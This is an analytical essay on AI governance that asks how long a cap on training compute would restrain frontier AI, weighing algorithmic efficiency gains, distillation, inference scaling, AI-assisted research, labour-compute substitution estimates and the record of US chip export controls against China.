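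Pachocki wants developers to set shared limits on loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Better pretraining methods erode a cap on compute, but they could not erode a limit on loss, because any method that lowered the loss would bring the developer closer to the limit. However, a limit on loss does not account for gains from post-training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal pretraining loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, which is uncertain, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

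Loss is also easier to manipulate than an operation count. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite loss but could still be highly capable. And companies could use the time between limits to find better ways to train, a worry Lorica attributes to Anthropic.

### Learning from stronger models

Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can also lower the compute needed. In ordinary pretraining, the text supplies one correct next token at each position. The stronger model can supply its probabilities for all possible next tokens, so the model being trained also learns which other answers were nearly right. The stronger model can also write step-by-step solutions to problems for which the web offers only a final answer.

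A teacher can save the most compute where the student would otherwise have to learn by trial and error. Suppose a student with 30 billion parameters solves a kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. At two operations per parameter per token, the student uses 6 × 10^17 FLOP to find one correct solution. A teacher with 400 billion parameters that succeeds half the time needs 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, about 37 times less. Training the student on the solution takes another 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP. If the rules don't count the teacher's compute, as MIRI's definitions appear not to, the amount that counts toward the ceiling falls more than 300-fold.

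However, a student model seldom gets far beyond its teacher by imitation alone, and a small network cannot store everything in a large one. If a cap prevents anyone from training stronger teachers, developers can use imitation to catch up with the exempt old models but should gain little from it after that. Past estimates of g may therefore be too high for a world with a working cap, especially if they measure how little compute later developers needed to match something that others had already built. Catching up could still take developers a long way, because the largest old models are far above MIRI's ceiling and could produce better training material than their usual answers if given more time on each problem.

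### Lowering the cap and watching the runs below it

A government would have to divide the cap by g every year to preserve the original margin. If efficiency tripled annually, MIRI's ceiling would drop from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP in five years. It would fall below 10^22, where the draft's monitoring now begins, after 4.2 years, or after two years if efficiency grew tenfold annually. Runs that small need only a few chips, so inspectors would then have to look for clusters too small to stand out in electricity records.

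The parties could agree in advance on a schedule for lowering the cap, to avoid renegotiating it each time. But they would have to guess the rate. If they planned for threefold annual gains and the gains were actually tenfold, a 1,000-fold margin would last 5.7 years, compared with three under a fixed cap. If the gains were only twofold, the schedule would outlaw more harmless systems every year. Annual reviews, as in Miotti's draft, could respond to evidence. But developers hold most of that evidence, and one whose methods had just become much more efficient would have a strong incentive not to disclose it.

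Governments could gather their own evidence of efficiency gains by inspecting training runs somewhat below the ceiling, as the MIRI draft proposes for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If a run of 10^23 FLOP produced a model as good as one that used to take 10^25, inspectors would know that efficiency had risen a hundredfold and could ask for a lower ceiling. If efficiency tripled each year (g = 3), a system that initially needed 10^24 FLOP to train would stay within the monitored range for 4.2 years. At g = 60, it would stay there for 1.1 years.

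Inspectors could hardly confirm such a gain without seeing the code or testing the model. If some inspectors came from a rival government, careful inspection might spread the methods that weaken the cap. A developer could also test a new method in runs below 10^22 FLOP and show inspectors only ordinary work.

### Restricting research

Governments could instead try to slow the growth of efficiency by restricting AI research, as Scher and colleagues propose. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would probably be necessary if governments wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Ideally, the restrictions would cover only research that makes AI more capable in general, so people could keep working on narrower and safer uses. That line would be hard to draw, because a better way to train networks can be used for both medical research and chatbots.

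If restrictions cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.3-fold, a 1,000-fold margin would last 26 years, much closer to the decades that Scher and colleagues think safety research could take. Even a weak ban that cut the yearly gain to twofold would add almost four years.

Inspectors enforcing limits on algorithmic research would lose the main advantage of a compute cap, which is that large training runs require thousands of chips. The Transformer's inventors needed only eight, well within the number the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, and Barnett's earlier study shows that some innovations take hardly any computation. Inspectors would therefore have to watch people, and Barnett suggests keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance the most capable systems, so other governments might notice if a state recruited many of them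 for a secret project. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and AI systems able to do the research themselves would make controls on people far less effective.

States would have even more trouble reassuring each other. A government that keeps foreign inspectors out of its military data centers may also keep them out of its classified research programs. Barnett notes that this secrecy is a problem even if no such program exists, because the other side cannot be sure. A ban on publishing would be easier to check and would slow the spread of new methods to other companies and countries. But it would not restrain a laboratory that kept its discoveries to itself, and could leave that laboratory further ahead.

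Barnett classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Governments can recall chips or close a data center, but they cannot make researchers everywhere forget a published method. If efficiency triples each year, delaying a cap by a year reduces the margin as much as tripling the cap would.

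## Gaining capability by running models longer or in greater numbers

A developer that has reached a cap on training compute can still get better results by using more inference compute, which does not count toward the cap. With enough inference compute, a model trained within the cap might match one trained above it on some tasks, possibly including the research that produces better algorithms.

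### Longer reasoning, more attempts and more copies

The simplest method is to let a model reason for longer on one task. It writes out intermediate steps, finds mistakes and tries other approaches before answering. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised OpenAI's o1 from about 20% to about 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026).

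A developer can also run many separate attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it within 100 attempts and a 99% chance within 500. The extra attempts help only if someone can recognize the correct answer, for example by running a program or checking a proof. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) derives a general rule for tasks where every attempt is scored. The best of n attempts beats the best of m with probability n/(n + m), because each attempt is equally likely to be the best. Ten attempts therefore beat one attempt ten times out of eleven, and it takes a hundred attempts to beat those ten equally often.

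The third method is to divide a large job among many copies of a model. Epoch AI points out that twice as many copies can do about twice as much work, provided that the work can be divided. The chips that trained a model can run many copies of it. For example, 10,000 H100s trained the 300-billion-parameter network from the first section in seven weeks. At the same rate of computation, those chips could produce 6.7 million tokens a second, enough for about 130,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. The real number would be lower, since inference usually uses less of the processors' capacity than training does.

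The three methods compete for the same chips. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, notes in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if each task takes 100 times as much inference compute, a company can handle only 1% as many at once.

### The exchange rate between training and inference

Villalobos and Atkinson made the first widely used estimate in 2023. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their estimate that each technique for trading one kind of compute for the other can reduce training compute by roughly a factor of ten while increasing inference compute by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Repeated attempts can replace a thousandfold increase in training compute if answers are easy to check, but this takes a million times as much inference compute. If answers are hard to check, repeated attempts can replace only a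 tenfold increase, using about 28 times as much inference compute.

Ord's essay turns such estimates into a rule of thumb. If a developer multiplies inference compute by m, then

effective training compute = actual training compute × m^0.7

Making up a tenfold shortfall in training therefore takes about 27 times as much inference compute.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer estimate, based on a comparison of published test results. To score 70% on a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a 25-fold difference, but the two counts differ by a factor of about 14. The difference in compute is smaller still, because each token from a smaller network takes less compute.

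Suppose a capped developer trains a network of about 90 billion parameters with 10^24 FLOP, and an uncapped rival trains one of about 290 billion with 10^25. Both use the Chinchilla rule to divide their compute between network size and data. The rival's model needs 10,000 tokens to complete a task.

| | Rival | Capped developer, by the measured token ratio | Capped developer, by Ord's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
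| Tokens per task | 10,000 | 144,000 | 850,000 |
| Inference compute per task (FLOP) | 5.8 × 10^15 | 2.6 × 10^16 | 1.5 × 10^17 |
| H100s needed for 100 million tasks a day | 17,000 | 76,000 | 450,000 |
| Tasks before the capped developer has used more compute in total | | 440 million | 60 million |

The capped developer saves 9 × 10^24 FLOP on training but uses extra compute on every task. At 100 million tasks a day, the extra compute cancels the saving within five days. For a million difficult research problems, however, the smaller model uses less compute overall. Inference scaling is therefore a poor substitute for training in a mass market but a good one for a small number of very valuable tasks. This is a problem for the argument that a cap removes the prize, because the part of the prize that most worries advocates depends on those few valuable tasks.

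A larger shortfall in training compute is harder to make up. Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it had 10,000 times the inference compute. MIRI's ceiling would then permit roughly the same capability as Aguirre's. But Ord also warns that many techniques stop helping long before inference compute has increased that much, although companies are quickly finding ways to use more.

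### Where returns flatten

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five sets of tasks. The models could summarize their earlier work and submit as many answers as they liked. The gains below are averages, measured from the upper end of each test's usual token budget.

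| Task | Token budget | Gain in percentage points | Where returns flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | Earlier for the two oldest models than for most newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | Below 5 million for most models |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | Not by 10 million |
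| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | Varied by model |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 (benchmark's own points) | Within 16,000 |

On a separate set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The FrontierMath average covers only twelve problems, and results varied widely. The scoring was also lenient, because a model got credit if any of its answers was right, even if it later gave a different one. In half of the runs, the model was also told whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra tokens added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

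Liu and colleagues went further, giving four coding agents up to 100 million tokens per session on fourteen open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up chip software. At first, several agents gained more from continuing than from fresh attempts, because they built on their own work. At the largest budgets, all four gained less from continuing than from starting again. On one packing problem, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions would beat a single long session about 82% of the time and ten short ones about 89% of the time. In a programming contest, the agents levelled off within a day, while the best human competitors kept improving for days and overtook them, so more tokens evidently did not fully substitute for learning from experience.

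The returns to extra inference also depend on the underlying model. Ruiloba Portilla compared two models that OpenAI released together, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. The larger model scored higher at every reasoning setting, and on a test of scientific programming it gained about five times as much from additional tokens. On an easier test of customer service tasks, the smaller model gained at least as much. The comparison involves only one pair of models, but it suggests that on the hardest tasks, extra inference is least able to substitute for training compute.

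However, Ruiloba Portilla found that newer models could generally use more tokens before their scores levelled off. Newer models also need fewer tokens to reach a given score. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, a 27-fold cost disadvantage would disappear in one and a half to two years. A cap might slow this decline, since some of it comes from training small models to imitate new, larger ones.

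### Many chips to train, few to run

The difference between the hardware needed to train a model and to run it matters as much for enforcement as the exchange rate does. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they would fit on the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, which have about 1.3 terabytes of memory. Those chips could run perhaps 200 copies of the 300-billion-parameter network.

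Inspectors therefore have their best chance of detecting a forbidden model while it is still in training. Once the run ends, the model's owner can move the weights to a cluster too small for satellites or electricity records to reveal. Seizing the original data center would not solve the problem, because developers routinely save many copies during training. Barnett says nobody knows how to prove to another government that all of them are gone. If the model could do AI research, its owner could keep using it for that with only a few chips.

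Barnett's plan lets people keep running existing models because it assumes they are not catastrophically dangerous. If longer reasoning or better software made one that dangerous, governments would also have to monitor inference, including on small clusters, which Barnett thinks might be prohibitively difficult.

### AI-run research

When AI systems do AI research, developers can use inference compute to find better algorithms. Copies of a model propose changes to the training method, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. If a change works, it produces a more capable model from the same amount of training compute, and that model can then do better research. A developer could repeat this cycle without exceeding the cap.

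Anthropic has published the most direct measurement of AI's contribution to AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes, because the remaining 74% can still limit the overall pace.

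METR examined the second question inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI, mostly through help to human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The estimate still supports a more modest version of Amodei's claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about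 the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors.

How much further AI labor could speed up research depends on how far experiments, which need compute of their own, hold it back. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding once took half of a researcher's time and nothing else became faster, output per researcher would rise by 8^0.5, or 2.8 times. Kwa settles on about 2.5, partly because AI may write longer or less useful code. Kwa then cites a formula in which

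research speed = (labor speed)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

A 2.8-fold gain in labor speed gives a 1.8-fold gain in research speed, and doubling research speed takes a 3.5-fold gain in labor. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that doubling research speed takes about a 5-fold gain in labor, and discusses an Anthropic estimate that implies a gain closer to 40-fold.

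These figures are roughly similar for the present but imply very different futures. If AI made research labor 100 times faster while compute for experiments stayed fixed, and the same relationships held, research would go about 13 times faster on Kwa's formula, 7 times on Redwood's figure and 2.4 times on Anthropic's. If algorithmic efficiency had been tripling each year, a 1,000-fold margin under a cap would then last about six months, ten months, or two years and eight months, respectively, instead of 6.3 years.

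Present agents seem far from a hundredfold gain. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tested agents on improving other models through post-training. On grade-school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, agents used additional tokens to refine their initial strategy but did not find a better one. More copies of such an agent would presumably repeat many of the same ideas.

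Developers can also use inference to create training material. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. A network that judged moves without looking ahead guided a search through thousands of possible continuations, which produced better moves than the network could alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict those better moves without the search, and repeated the process. Go has clear winners, and mathematics and programming have checkable answers, but it is less clear that the method works for research judgment. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for such a cycle exist among language models, with cheap inference and small networks, but finds no direct evidence that companies are running it. The MIRI draft would apparently count only the training rounds toward its cap, not the search.

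### Large clusters and weak base models

Barnett partly answers these worries. If dangerous capability requires a lot of inference, only large clusters can supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those. The 130,000 copies in the earlier example need a data center with 10,000 H100s, large enough for satellites to see. Sixteen chips support about 200 copies, which could help a secret research team but would hardly replace a leading company's staff and computers.

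This answer is weaker for inference than for training. Ord points out that inference is much easier to spread over many locations, because copies working on separate tasks rarely need to exchange data. Fifty hidden clusters of 16 chips each could run about 10,000 copies. Detecting a cluster also does not stop its owner from using it for AI research. Even after confirming that a data center was only running models, inspectors would have to learn what the models were working on, or check that the chips ran only approved models. Both would intrude much further on customers and trade secrets than a power meter does.

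The limits of a weaker base model give more protection. In the tests described above, extra tokens mostly helped models with tasks they could already partly do, and helped least when a task required a new strategy. A training cap set well below the compute needed for superintelligence should therefore leave a gap that inference alone cannot close. But this protection lasts only while the base model stays weak, and better algorithms make the base model both stronger and better at using longer reasoning.

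### A limit on operating speed

Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on a system's running speed is unusual because it restricts inference directly. *Keep the Future Human* equates this limit to about 100,000 H100s, but at the working speed assumed here, it equals 250,000. Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP also covers inference to some extent, because it applies to all the compute that goes into an output. A system running at the speed limit would reach that ceiling in 116 days if each result fed into the next without a significant human contribution.

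The speed limit's effect on ordinary business would depend on how regulators measure speed. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define speed as the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the previous output. They suggest approximating this by the speed of the whole cluster.

Under the definition, customers would not notice the limit. One copy of the 300-billion-parameter network, writing 50 tokens a second, uses 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about one three-millionth of the limit. A thousand copies working on one customer's problem would still be far below it.

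Under the approximation, the limit would apply to everything a cluster does for all its users. A company handling 20 million conversations at once would need 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s and would have to divide its service among at least six separate clusters. A busy cluster could not borrow capacity from an idle one, but the service could continue because the conversations are independent.

Because the limit is so high, it also does little to restrain AI-run research. It would allow more than three million copies of that network to work together on one project. To hold a project to 1,000 copies, regulators would have to lower the limit to 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or about 75 H100s. At that limit, ordinary conversations would still be legal under the definition, but the company would need 20,000 separate clusters under the approximation.

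A strict speed limit would allow commercial use only if regulators could tell which computations contribute to which output. They would have to trace how copies exchange results and decide when a human has changed a result enough to restart the compute count. A laboratory could exploit that rule by having employees make small edits. This would be much more complicated than counting chips.

Operations per second are also an imperfect measure of how much work a cluster can do. Chips often wait for data from memory while generating text, so Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an index that compares inference hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. If both trends continued, the number of agents a developer could run under a fixed limit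 on operations per second would rise by nearly 80% a year.

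## Whether talent, data and research can replace compute

With limits on training and running speed, developers could still compete by using any other input they can buy, discover or steal. How long a cap holds depends partly on how well these inputs can replace compute.

### What a capped developer can still add

Research staff are the most obvious substitute for compute. Leading AI companies have been doubling or tripling their headcount each year, according to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and researchers' salaries have made up about a third of the cost of training models. A company that could no longer spend money on ever larger training runs could instead hire more people or run more AI systems that do research.

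A developer at the cap could also buy better data. Developers already spend heavily on post-training material, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, while the supply of post-training data could keep growing, especially if AI systems help design the tasks.

Engineering helps a developer less under a compute cap than in a chip shortage. If chips do useful work half the time, better software can at most double their output. A developer short of chips can use that gain to train a larger model, while one already at the cap can only finish the same permitted run sooner and fit more experiments into a year.

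A developer that steals a method doesn't have to run the experiments that led to it. Theft therefore shortens leads, but it cannot take the thief beyond the best method anyone has found. Secrecy adds no capability, but it lengthens a company's lead because rivals cannot copy a method they don't know. Under a cap, rivals also cannot make up for a worse method with a larger training run, so a cap would probably make both secrecy and spying more rewarding.

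A developer can also use its whole compute allowance on a specialized model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy pays for. AI research can speed itself up even if only the narrow ones improve. A model trained to be good at AI research and little else could therefore help the developer look for methods that make the cap ineffective, even if the model had limited commercial value.

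Inputs such as talent, data and research defeat a cap if they let a developer win the largest part of the prize with a legal training run. Better data and specialization can improve a model directly, but most of the other inputs have to work through research that finds ways to get more from each computing operation. Their effect depends on how fast research can advance when research labor grows but compute does not.

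### A model of substitution

Economists often use the following function for questions of this kind:

Y = (0.5C^ρ + 0.5R^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here C is the compute available for experiments, R is research labor (human or AI), and Y is the rate of research progress. All three start at 1. The number ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either holds back research progress.

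Suppose that compute stays at 1 and research labor rises to 100. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and

Y = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98

More labor shrinks only the second term in the denominator, so Y can never exceed 2. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² = 30

| Elasticity | Y with 10 times the labor | Y with 100 times the labor | Y with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
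| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

Because Y is a rate, a limit on Y slows progress without stopping it, so even in the most favorable row of the table a cap lasts only for a limited time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year when Y is 1, a 1,000-fold margin under a cap lasts 6.3 years. It lasts 3.2 years when Y is 1.98 and about two and a half months when Y is 30. These figures ignore the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find.

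The elasticity matters more if AI systems supply the research labor and each improvement speeds up the next. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when this cycle would run away. If the elasticity is above 1, the cycle could run away as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, extra labor soon stops helping, and a runaway would require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that human researchers alone could set it off. They consider this fairly implausible.

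The formula uses equal weights for convenience. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives compute a weight of about two-thirds. With that weight and an elasticity of 1, a hundredfold increase in labor raises the rate of progress 4.6-fold, compared with tenfold under equal weights.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of how easily compute and researchers can replace each other at leading AI companies. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily replace one with the other should have shifted strongly toward compute.

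The companies appear to have used more compute per employee as wages rose relative to the price of compute. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, meaning that compute per employee rose by about that percentage for each 1% rise in relative wages. On this estimate, research labor can replace compute fairly easily, and a compute limit would do little to hold back a developer with enough researchers.

Whitfill and Wu then tried another version of the model, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. The number of such experiments a company can afford is

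E = x × (research compute / training compute)

where x reflects how well researchers can predict large-scale results from small tests. Frontier models grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive over the decade, even though each operation became cheaper. In this version the elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

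The two results therefore support opposite conclusions about a cap, and the data are too weak to show which is right. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. The researchers had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that in every year each company spent a third as much on it as on training. This assumption holds constant the number of frontier experiments, one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that this second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much over time.

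The ratio may also be far from a third. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with seven others, cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That would make the ratio nine to one. The definitions differ, and an error in the ratio would not affect the elasticities if it stayed constant over the years. But with a gap this large, the error could easily have changed over time, which would affect them.

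The higher estimate also depends heavily on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and research labor complements rather than substitutes. Even at 0.89, a hundredfold increase in research labor still speeds up progress about sevenfold, and the limit on the speedup as labor keeps growing is in the hundreds. An elasticity slightly below 1 would thus rule out endless acceleration, but not an acceleration large enough to exhaust a cap within a year.

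The version that makes compute look most essential also poses a problem for a cap on training, because a low cap would relieve the shortage of full-size experiments. Suppose a company has 10^26 FLOP a year for research. If its frontier models also take 10^26 FLOP, it can run one full-size experiment a year. If a cap limits everyone's models to 10^24 FLOP, it can run a hundred, all aimed at improving the models that the law allows. Compute stays fixed, as in the calculation above, only if chips are scarce or governments also limit the compute used for research.

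### The estimates of 2026

No better estimate had appeared by late 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the 2025 findings inconclusive and proposes three ways to settle the question. Companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. They could run the same experiment more cheaply with AI systems in place of human researchers. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

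*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) considers a related elasticity, which measures how well AI researchers can replace human ones across research tasks. No one has estimated it either. Growth models use values of 0.5, 0.61 or 0.67, based on how machines and workers replace each other in the wider economy. With 0.61 as the central value, AI progress became self-accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, even with the number of human researchers and the chips running the AI researchers held fixed. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it cannot show whether limiting that compute would prevent the acceleration.

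Others have borrowed elasticities from other settings. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a value of about 0.83, at which even unlimited superintelligent labor would speed up progress only about 30-fold. It also quotes an Epoch AI argument based on American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labor and capital is about 0.7. Manufacturing is a doubtful guide to AI research. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by perhaps eight orders of magnitude, and research labor by only three or four. If the two were strong complements over such a range, companies would long ago have had more compute than their staff could use, yet they keep buying more.

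The elasticity may also change once compute becomes scarce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several ways around a shortage. Researchers could get better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, make each experiment cheaper, choose approaches that rely less on compute, or look for improvements that need no experiments. Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that much of the dispute depends on whether the most important improvements need a lot of compute to demonstrate. Past innovations provide mixed evidence on that point.

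There is some direct evidence that thought can replace experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) gave an AI researcher, Claude Opus 5.0, research tasks and measured how much its discoveries reduced the compute needed for training. The gains rose as the model used more tokens, across three reasoning-effort settings and a fourth setup that made it keep thinking between experiments. The model also searched the literature more widely. This suggests that the elasticity of substitution between thought and experiments is above zero for such tasks, but the test covers one model and provides little evidence of how far the gains would continue.

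### Export controls and the Chinese developers

American restrictions on chip sales to China are the closest real example of a compute limit, though they apply to only some of the competitors. Since 2022 the United States has barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips. Chinese developers responded by using more efficient methods, chips in other countries and the outputs of American models.

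DeepSeek is the best-known example of the first response. It trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules at the time. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It would have taken about 6 × 10^25 if the model had used every parameter for every token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision and wrote its own software to work around the slow connections.

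Only some of V3's efficiency techniques would help under a legal cap. The sparse network reduces the number of operations. The 8-bit arithmetic and faster communication save time on scarce chips, but under the MIRI draft the operation count would be the same with or without them. Even with all these techniques, training V3 took more than three times the compute that MIRI's ceiling would allow.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use limited resources well. Barnett expects the controls to do little to slow rivals' algorithmic progress, because they probably have enough hardware for the experiments. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations Barnett cataloged for V3, although companies tend to cite their own work. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025),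 Amodei accepted that DeepSeek had come close to American models in some respects at lower cost, but thought this made the controls more important.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) defends the controls at greater length and describes better algorithms as a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it. A company with more chips can run more experiments, find more improvements and apply each one to a larger model. Anthropic sells models in competition with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the argument fits the observation that methods often help large training runs more than small ones, and Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories name compute as a main constraint.

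Efficient methods also only partly explain China's results. Chinese companies have used smuggled chips as well as chips in other countries. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centers on American chips that they could not legally import. Anthropic also accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train on them. A former ByteDance researcher has described this practice, known as distillation, as a shortcut that spares companies the cost of building their own data.

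Using all these methods, Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to their American rivals. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Liu (2026) reported in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* that the release revived doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive strategy, although analysts still expected demand for compute to rise. By late November the outlook for Chinese developers had worsened, and Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

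Washington had by then restricted Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Earlier controls covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects this to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

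If that forecast is right, Moonshot's talent cannot quickly make up for the lost chips. But the forecast is not enough to determine the elasticity. In the model, the compute loss that would halve a developer's progress is two-thirds if the elasticity is 0.5, three-quarters if it is 1, and about five-sixths if it is 2. Uncertainty about how much compute was lost could easily hide the differences between these cases. A company with fewer chips also takes longer to train each model, even if its research continues at full speed.

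A larger and lasting shortage would be more informative. Anthropic cites a study estimating that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. With an elasticity of 2, Chinese developers could match the American rate of research by employing 2.9 times as many researchers. With an elasticity of 1, they would need 11 times as many. With an elasticity of 0.5, their own research could never exceed 18% of the American rate, however many researchers they employed. A gap of only months does not rule out the last case, because Chinese developers did not depend on their own research alone.

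### A limit on one side and a cap on all

Under export controls, the restricted side can learn from an unrestricted leader. Chinese developers can read about American methods, train on the outputs of American models and use those models as research assistants. If everyone obeyed the same cap, nobody would be training larger models for others to copy. That would make much of what Chinese companies achieved with little compute harder to repeat.

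The leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can now improve their models by buying more chips. Under a universal cap, their researchers would also look for methods that work in small training runs, and they would have far more chips for experiments than DeepSeek had. China's experience may therefore overstate how well a restricted developer can keep up with a leader and understate how quickly the whole field would learn to do more within a limit.

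Export controls and caps also affect the race differently. Export controls try to determine who wins, but they don't reduce the value of winning. Anthropic hopes that stricter controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and warns that companies in a close race would feel pressure to release models without proper precautions. That agrees with the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a wider lead lets the leader take more care. But the follower still wants to catch up, and the leader may prefer to use its advantage to go faster. Amodei has argued that a temporary lead in AI could become a lasting one. A government that believes its rival could gain such a lead has a strong reason to keep racing. A cap that held would prevent either side from building the systems that make the lead so valuable.

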